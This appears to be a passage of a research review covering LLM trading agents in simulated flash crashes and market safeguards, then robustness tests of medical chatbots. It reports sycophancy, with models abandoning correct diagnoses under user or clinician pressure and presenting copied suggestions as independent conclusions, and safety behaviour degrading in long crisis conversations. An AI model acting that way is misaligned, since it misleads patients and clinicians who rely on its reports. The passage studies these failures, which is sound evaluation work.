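US exchanges keep the price of a large stock within a band around its average over the previous five minutes, set at 5% either side in these simulations. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Trading never paused in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average and the band fell along with the price. The band still limited the fall to 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the imitation of 2010, trading paused about twice per run and the price fell by 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

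Wang and Saxena then tested protections that the 15 designs lack. An automatic freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without input from the model. Hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A source check lets agents act on a headline only after a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

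| Setting | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Imitation of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no protection | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze and the limits respond to prices and losses, so a more convincing story cannot bypass them. The source check is more fragile. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of headline runs.

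A loss limit helps only if it stops the agent from trading. When agents instead sold their shares automatically at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold.

The freeze also causes false alarms in calm markets, where it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. When the stock's true value fell by 8%, agents without the freeze drove the price at least 9.6% below the new value. Investors who sold near the bottom therefore did worse than those who held, which lessens the concern that a freeze would trap investors after real bad news.

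### The assumptions behind the crash

Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time and ran most settings 30 times. The table shows how often the false headline caused a flash crash. All the agents used DeepSeek, except in the row that mixes models.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
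| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
| The three models are mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Agents have five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Value traders buy twice as much | 0% | 100% |

Timing makes the largest difference. In the main version, the agents shared a four-minute cycle, though they never all acted in the same second. Giving agents different cycle lengths prevented most crashes with 400 agents, but with 600 the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Real customers' agents probably run on varied schedules, so the version with varied cycles is more realistic.

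Whether the agents use the same model matters less than whether they react the same way. Mixing the models hardly changed the headline result because all three sell in response to the report. In the scenario modelled on 2010, where the models react differently, mixing them reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the depth of the stock's market. These simulations model a thinly traded stock, and crashing a market five times as deep took 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react to the same report within minutes.

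Another assumption is that one short prompt can represent a whole trading system. Wang and Saxena tried a prompt in which analysts summarise the market and a risk manager urges caution, but DeepSeek and Luna still usually sold. They conclude that designs with several roles have the same weakness. Their earlier results in *Fake News, Real Crashes* give reason to doubt this, because a team of separate analysts reporting to an aggregator resisted most false news. A population of such teams might not crash the market, but the simulation did not include one.

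### Do models act alike?

Other research supports the idea that different models make similar trades. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that stronger models make more similar errors, based on seven models' responses to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left for each pair of models. Because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, they are not independent observations, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the finding.

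The same researchers found that acting alike can be useful. In their simulated market, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite brought the price closer to the true value as more of them took part. The benefit disappeared when every agent read repeated comments saying that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower estimate. In a market made up entirely of such agents, the price then strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Every agent in a given market used the same model and read the same comments, so the experiment shows what correlated errors can do, but not how often they would arise.

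Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), whom Wang and Saxena cite, found similar evidence in forecasting, where ten models trained on human preferences were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than human participants did and relied mostly on their own information. They also cite a test in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their input. These findings are compatible because agents that ignore one another can still sell at the same time if they all read the same report. The headline crash requires only this shared reaction. The deeper fall in the simulation of the 2010 crash is closer to herding, since DeepSeek agents sold partly in response to a price that other sellers had lowered.

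None of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed measures herding among agents in live trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, describes simultaneous selling by similar agents as a plausible mechanism but does not claim that it has happened.

### The Bank of England's warning

In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

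Wang and Saxena summarise the speech as a warning that agents could trigger a market meltdown, but Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. In April, in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that she expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly". Her remarks about current use concern firms, whereas each agent in Wang and Saxena's simulation trades for one retail investor.

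## Tests with ordinary inputs that differ from the test set

Distribution shift at a clinic can come from changes in wording, language, type of case or time. For example, patients may write in Somali, or use a chatbot two years after its developer collected the training examples. Researchers have studied each of these changes, and their results are more relevant to daily use than attack success rates are, because clinics are certain to receive such inputs. But a model can score lower on an altered test without being worse at medicine than its original score suggested.

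### Exam questions without the familiar answer

Developers often report scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in some of these questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models tested did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model lost how much.

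Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would keep its score, so they take the drop as a sign that the models match patterns instead. However, the altered questions are also harder, because a model has to reject every specific answer, including some that are nearly right, rather than just recognise the best option. Doctors might lose points too, but the study had no human participants. The drop also doesn't prove that the models had memorised the questions, since a model that had never seen them could still prefer a specific answer to "none". Patients do not offer a list of options, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would mislead them.

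A milder change to the instructions had a smaller effect. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) told 16 models that more than one option could be correct, instead of the usual instruction that only one is. The median score fell from 86% to 80%. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90%, while the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%. The medical content was identical, so these three models lost points because of how they handled the instruction.

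Pan and colleagues' best-known figure is far more alarming. In their main test, 94% of the models' initially correct answers became wrong. But an automated attacker chose among six kinds of alteration, read the model's replies and had up to five rounds to find something that worked, so the figure does not measure how models handle ordinary inputs.

Their results on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with grading criteria written by physicians, are more relevant to a clinic. The best model, o3, scored only 42% on the selected questions, even when they were unaltered. GPT-4o also dropped in the ranking, while MedGemma rose. A clinic that chose its model by exam score could therefore pick the wrong one.

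### Typing errors, tone and rephrasing

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered the style of patients' messages but not the clinical facts. The alterations included typing errors, extra white space, missing gender markers, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language (Zewe, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). These changes made the treatment recommendations of GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med less accurate.

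Some sensitivity to tone may be reasonable, because a frightened message can be a sign of serious illness. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compared how models and clinicians decided whether a patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed further resources. When only the patient's gender or the style of the text changed, the models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own voice.

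Spelling matters less on exam questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which GPT-4 kept its score after three characters were changed and lost about 3% when the answer options were reordered. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered performance by 20% for Llama 2 7B and 38% for Mistral, both small models, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. Small changes in style may have altered the triage decisions more easily because the choice between staying at home and seeing a doctor can be close, whereas an exam question usually has one clearly best answer.

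Alkaeed also tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, all old by now. They usually handled synonyms but often failed when sentences had a different structure. In one example, rewording the description of a wheezing smoker changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. These findings need caution because software made the substitutions, and some wrong answers may be due to errors it introduced into the questions. It correctly replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", but it also replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope".

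### Other languages

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages with questions based on MedlinePlus, a US government health website with professional translations. In one test, the models were instructed to say when they were unsure, and the score was the share of cases in which they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 84% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, for which much less training text exists. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 91% to 24.5% between the same two groups.

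Specialised medical training did not help. OpenBioLLM-8B, UltraMedical and MMed-Llama scored only 40% to 42% even in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali. One weakness of the score is that a model that declined every question would do very well on it but be useless to patients.

In another test, Ghosh and colleagues introduced a risk factor, such as a family history of a disease, and then told the model to disregard it. They measured how similar the reply was to the model's reply without the risk factor. GPT-4o-mini's average similarity was 0.78 in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Chinese, and 0.74 in those with the least. DeepSeek-R1's averages were 0.75 and 0.68. These scores measure stability rather than accuracy, since two replies with the same mistake would count as similar.

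Language seems to be a smaller obstacle when models answer exam questions in widely used languages. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examinations of 2019 and 2025. These scores are encouraging for patients in Japan, but they are little evidence of how the models would perform in a clinic in northern Nigeria.

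### Real clinical cases

Exam questions are tidier than the cases doctors find difficult. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 100 cases in ten specialties from real questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. For each case, three physicians rated the benefit and harm of possible actions, 4,249 in all. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering.

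A doctor who followed the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than following any of the systems.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a critical test. These are hard for a doctor to notice because an incomplete plan can look complete. Harmful recommendations were rarer. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an immunotherapy drug, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose with precautions. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist.

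The omission figures partly reflect strict grading. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Asking for a complete plan improved the general-purpose models, which suggests that some had omitted actions because their replies were brief, not because of missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues also caution that their rates do not measure real injuries. The cases had puzzled a primary-care doctor, so routine visits may be easier.

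The benchmark also tests robustness directly. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the recommendation, such as an extra item in the medical history. Real medical records are full of such irrelevant details. Every model scored lower on the changed cases, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general-purpose models.

### Users who change over time

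A chatbot's users and their habits change after its training ends. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this using English queries from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a collection of real queries to OpenAI's models. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on prompts from one period, place or group of users, and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each version with the same base model trained on prompts like those in the test, using GPT-4o to judge which gave the better reply.

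The table gives averages over the three base models. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of WildChat prompts score 0.96 against each other. The user groups differ in when people started using the service and how often they used it.

| What differed between training and test | Similarity of prompts | Lost to the competitor | Beat the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
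| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract gives the overall result as a "73% average loss", meaning that the competitor won 73% of the comparisons, though a win can be narrow. The figure is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy.

Differences between the prompts cannot fully explain these results, because the user groups had the most similar prompts, yet their models lost almost as often as models from different places. One likely reason is that the two models in a time comparison could learn from the same early prompts, while the models in the other comparisons learned from separate groups of people. WildChat's answers also came from various OpenAI models, so a competitor may have learned from better answers as well as more relevant questions.

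The time comparison most closely resembles what happens to a clinic's chatbot as it ages. The disadvantage there was modest but tended to grow with the delay between training and use. Later prompts were often longer and gave more detailed instructions about format, which suggests that people had learned to ask for more. The experiment used small models, and the performance of a large general-purpose model that has seen a wider range of prompts might decline more slowly.

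The evidence on how models handle financial text from new periods is mostly indirect. GPT-4 succeeded with headlines published after its training, which suggests that recent news alone does not make a model fail. Hu and colleagues' test with missing figures shows that incomplete documents can cause failures. Old filings make a poor test because the training data may include what later happened to the company. A convincing test would use filings published after training ended and include kinds of company or document that the model had rarely seen.

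### Right once or right every time

Most of these tests report average accuracy, which can hide unreliable behaviour. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time still gives thousands of wrong answers a week if a hundred thousand patients use it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) therefore measured how consistently models answer correctly. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four versions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

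The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their strict scores, which require 16 correct answers in a row, averaged only 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and a strict score of 92.4%. If its errors were spread at random, its strict score would be only about 70%. It scored higher because it failed the same few questions nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right. A clinic can find the consistent errors by asking each test question once, but it has to ask repeatedly to find the occasional ones.

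A model that failed one version of a question usually answered the others correctly, so it seldom lacked the skill entirely. But some variants were harder than they looked, and in one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Errors in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

These scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row.

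The questions were new, and Kelly and colleagues have kept about four-fifths of them private, so memorised test items cannot explain the high single-try scores, and the inconsistency is real fragility. Memory still caused some failures. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Bedi and colleagues suspected the same problem in medical models.

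### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Newer models are clearly more consistent on these easy questions. The table compares successive models from the same product line, each at its highest tested level of reasoning. None of them were in the panel Kelly and colleagues used to select questions, so the selection did not directly bias the comparison against the older models.

| Older and newer model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
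|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6.2 Sol | 87% → 97% | 54% → 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Claude Fable 5.2 | 86% → 93% | 50% → 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% → 91% | 47% → 63% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% → 87% | 45% → 57% |

Part of this progress depends on the reasoning setting the operator chooses. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92% to 74% at the low setting, and on mathematical and rule-following questions it fell from 98% to 57%. A clinic that chooses the low setting to save money or time may get a much less reliable chatbot than it would expect from the published score.

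The medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is older. Performance dropped least for models that reason before answering in Bedi and colleagues' test, and these models also handled Pan and colleagues' change of instruction best. The studies of patients' writing style and of less widely used languages mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact figures no longer describe the best systems. But the weakness persisted in mid-2026, when every model in Wu and colleagues' tests, including GPT-5.5, did worse after irrelevant details of a case changed.

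## Tests of pressure and length in conversation

A patient who dislikes a chatbot's answer can argue with it. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient on warfarin not to take ibuprofen, and she replies that her cousin, a nurse, says the combination is fine. The model then receives the whole conversation as input, including her claim and everything the chatbot wrote earlier. An early mistake can therefore affect later answers, which may be why unsafe advice usually persisted two turns after Lee and colleagues' attacks. A test that stops after one answer misses the effects of both the patient's pressure and the chatbot's earlier mistakes.

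### One more message after a correct answer

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, gave five models 1,273 exam questions from MedQA. After each answer, they sent one more message and asked for a final choice. In some messages, for example, the user said that a senior clinician preferred a particular wrong option. The most damaging messages contained a passage that the user claimed to have found. GPT-4.1 wrote these passages to support the second most likely option without being medically inaccurate or contradicting the right answer.

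The table shows the share of correct answers. The two columns for suggestions are averages over several wordings.

| Model | No pressure | Wrong option suggested with the question | Wrong option suggested afterwards | "Found" passage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 89.3% | 48.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.1% | 89.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.6% | 87.0% | 32.5% |
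| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 24.4% |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so Claude's 13.5% means the passages steered it to wrong options rather than merely confusing it.

Manczak and colleagues conclude that models withstand misleading input in a first message but not in a later one. Their evidence is incomplete because they never put the passages in the first message. They did test suggestions in both positions, which allows a closer comparison, although the wording also differed. Claude did far worse when the suggestion came later, but the two GPT models lost only about three more points than when it came first, and MedGemma 4B lost no more. Much of the collapse therefore probably comes from the passages themselves, which contain several sentences of plausible argument.

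Claude's score also depended on how the user introduced a passage. It was 29.9% when the user called the same kind of passage "additional context" and 13.5% when the user claimed to have found it, while GPT-4.1's score hardly changed. Claude was the only model that lost much accuracy when the message just asked it to reconsider. Its score fell to 69.6% after a request to identify and remove its assumptions.

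More pressure did not always reduce accuracy more. When Manczak and colleagues sent several misleading messages in a row, 85% of the combinations reduced accuracy less than expected from the messages' separate effects.

### How long a correct answer lasts

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. They started with correct answers to questions in 39 subjects and sent up to eight follow-ups that tried to change them. The nine models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The *hazard* h(t) is the chance that a model gives its first wrong answer in round t if it has been right until then. The chance that it is still right after round t is

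S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

At a constant hazard of 10% per round, only 43% of the correct answers would remain after eight rounds. Of the 140 conversations that Li and colleagues set aside to test their predictions, 88 contained a wrong answer within eight rounds. *MedPRESS* (2026) applies a similar measure to medicine by recording the turn at which a model gives in to a patient's repeated pressure.

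Li and colleagues also measured how much each follow-up differed in meaning from the one before. Abrupt changes predicted failure, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The follow-ups used eight kinds of pressure, such as an emotional appeal or a claim of expert support, so an abrupt change may reflect a switch of tactic rather than a change of subject.

More surprisingly, the paper claims that greater total change over a conversation protects the model, perhaps because the model adapts. It contradicts this claim by describing the quarter of conversations with the most total change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds against at least 7.8 for low-risk ones. Total change also grows with every round a conversation survives, which could make it look protective even if it is not.

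A program based on these measurements warned of 76% of failures, typically two rounds ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that stayed correct. If only one conversation in a hundred failed, the same rates would produce about 25 false alarms for every correct warning.

### Agreement regardless of the facts

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or conform to their beliefs, whether or not the users are right. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this tendency to agree to training that suits consumer products better than clinical work.

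*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that medical sycophancy was 2.8 times as common when the user made a false claim after the model's answer as when the first question included the claim. In these longer exchanges, the odds of sycophancy were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for those who claimed to be medical students, and 1.23 times as high for those who claimed to be nurses. Claimed clinical experience alone therefore does not explain the differences.

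Fabricated evidence increased sycophancy when it came with the first question but reduced it when it came later. This seems to conflict with Manczak and colleagues' results, in which later passages did the most damage. One possible explanation is that those passages were meant to be accurate, so they contained no fabrication for the models to detect. But a model can also accept a complete invention. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B took one turn to replace its correct diagnosis with "Vorliera syndrome", a made-up condition that the simulated patient believed in.

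### When a clinician disagrees

A model is sometimes also right to change its answer. If a nurse tells the clinic's chatbot that the patient stopped taking warfarin months ago, the chatbot should revise its warning. A model should change its answer for a new fact or a sound argument, but not because someone just repeats an objection. A specialist's unexplained opinion falls in between, because it is some evidence but gives the model nothing to check. To tell good judgement from sycophancy, a test needs cases in which the model starts out wrong and the clinician is right, as well as the reverse.

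Lopez and colleagues ran both kinds of test on eight models in 21 configurations, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the first experiment, the models read a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. An expert's list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis. A misleading list, which left out that diagnosis and recommended poor next steps, made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, though the drop for GPT-4o was 29.8 points. The gain from expert lists is hard to interpret because the lists contained the answer, so a model could improve by copying.

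Copying is also hard for clinicians to notice, because the models presented copied items as their own conclusions even though Lopez and colleagues had told them to analyse each case independently. A doctor could mistake a copied answer for a second opinion that confirms the first. Of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

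In the second experiment, a clinician argued with the model's chosen diagnosis. The table shows how often the model switched.

| Model | Wrong at first, switched to the right diagnosis | Right at first, switched to a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% |

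GPT-4o and Llama agreed with nearly everything, so the clinician could learn almost nothing from their agreement. Reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. At these rates, arguing with GPT-5 produces a larger net gain in correct diagnoses with reasoning off if the clinician is right in more than about 40% of disagreements, and with reasoning on if the clinician is right less often. This assumes that either the model or the clinician is right in every disagreement. A hospital might therefore want different settings for specialists and trainees.

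Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, used 308 multiple-choice questions to test what makes an objection persuasive. GPT-4o abandoned 1.2% of its correct answers when a clinician named a wrong option without giving reasons, and 31.2% when the clinician supported the wrong option with fabricated reasoning. It corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers when given valid reasoning, compared with 19.6% when given an objection without reasoning. GPT-4o therefore responded more to valid reasoning than to fabricated reasoning, but still accepted fabricated reasoning far too often.

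The same model, GPT-4o, gave up 97% of its correct diagnoses in Lopez and colleagues' test. The wrong diagnoses suggested to it were more plausible than a typical wrong exam option, but this explains only part of the gap between the two tests, because GPT-4o also accepted 78.5% of the poorest suggestions. The difficulty of the cases and the multiple-choice format may account for the rest. Whatever the cause, a single figure for how easily a model gives in would be misleading.

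The style of an argument also affects models differently. Supporting reasons made GPT-5 without reasoning more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis (46% with reasons, 17% without), but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to accept one (43% with reasons, 74% without). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative.

The number of people who disagree with a model can sway it even when they offer no argument. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 2.8% of its correct answers when Zhu and colleagues told it that one physician disagreed, and 39.8% when they told it that three did. Adding that the current guideline supported the original answer reduced both figures to zero. The model had no way to check the guideline, so a false claim about it might protect a wrong answer just as well, though Zhu and colleagues did not test that.

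They also repeated the same objection to GPT-4o for ten rounds. Plain disagreement made it change 22.7% of its correct answers at some point, but it often changed back. When the objection named a wrong option, GPT-4o changed only 16% of its answers but usually kept the new one, and its final accuracy was slightly lower (84.1%, against 86.6% after plain disagreement). A test that counts only the first change would therefore wrongly rank plain disagreement as more harmful to accuracy.

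Lopez and colleagues found that when the clinician's notes began with an admission of uncertainty, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses they had lost to misleading notes, and still benefited from expert notes. This simple precaution relies on clinicians knowing when they are unsure. The study did not measure whether the models' answers changed the clinicians' minds.

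### Simulated users in crisis

A chatbot can harm a person with a delusion simply by agreeing warmly, even if the person never disputes an answer. Researchers mostly simulate these users because it would be unethical to expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that might make them worse.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user's delusion or other mental-health problem escalates. It scores whether the model confirms the delusion, helps the user do something harmful or offers a safety intervention. The scripts are fixed, so a good reply cannot calm the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) avoids this by having a language model play the user. It tests nine chatbots with 30 user profiles, each of which pairs one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, with one of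 six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky decision.

*SimAI* (2026) tested three models in long conversations with 42 simulated users. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. GPT-4o is about a year and a half older than the other two, so the ranking may reflect progress over time more than differences between companies.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked a sample of simulated messages for distress and delusional content. They read each message on its own, so their check cannot show whether a whole conversation develops as a real delusion would. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that none of the earlier delusion tests it reviews used real conversations between people and chatbots. *SimAI* leaves open whether its findings apply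 to real users.

Even a realistic simulation could measure only the chatbot's side of the conversation. A simulated user has no illness that can get worse, does not lose sleep and has no family who might step in. The researchers also choose which users to simulate, so a high failure rate does not show how often such conversations occur.

### What OpenAI has measured and changed

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI gave no failure rate or cause. One possible explanation comes from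 Wolf and colleagues' theory, which predicts that enough harmful text can outweigh safety training.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long conversations that the company had selected as likely to cause failures. OpenAI did not say how long these were, or whether the figure counts replies or whole conversations. In other difficult tests, scored automatically, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% with the August version of GPT-5 to 91% with the update for suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% for other mental-health problems. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the update than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts dispute some of what these tests count as failure.

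OpenAI designs some of its tests to be close to a worst case. These tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, according to the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI's public report on the model's safety. They show whether a new model can recover from earlier mistakes, but not how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

A user can also reveal a danger in one chat and make a harmless-looking request in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy that carries short factual notes about serious risks from one conversation to the next for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Related changes improved safe responses within a single long conversation by 50%. OpenAI did not publish the starting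 rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Later models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users react to the model and try to draw out unsafe replies. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies. None of these models is a leading model as of December 2026.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
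|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.5% | 97.6% | 94.7% |

On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its generation, did worse than both GPT-5.4 and the cheaper Terra. Sol broke OpenAI's policies in 14.4% of its replies, but OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this is not the rate in normal use. The figure counts replies, not conversations, so a few conversations could have contained many unsafe replies, or most could have contained just one.

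## Randomised studies with patients and physicians

Randomised studies can show what real people do with a chatbot's answers, which tests with simulated users cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of help and compare their decisions. Some of these studies also test whether doctors who review a model's advice notice when it is wrong, as medical uses of models commonly assume.

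### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

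One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another used one based on Llama 3, and a third used one based on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the whole scenario |
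|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers in each chatbot group did so. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot groups' odds of naming a relevant condition. Fewer than 44.2% of answers in each chatbot group identified the right level of care, about the same as in the group without a chatbot.

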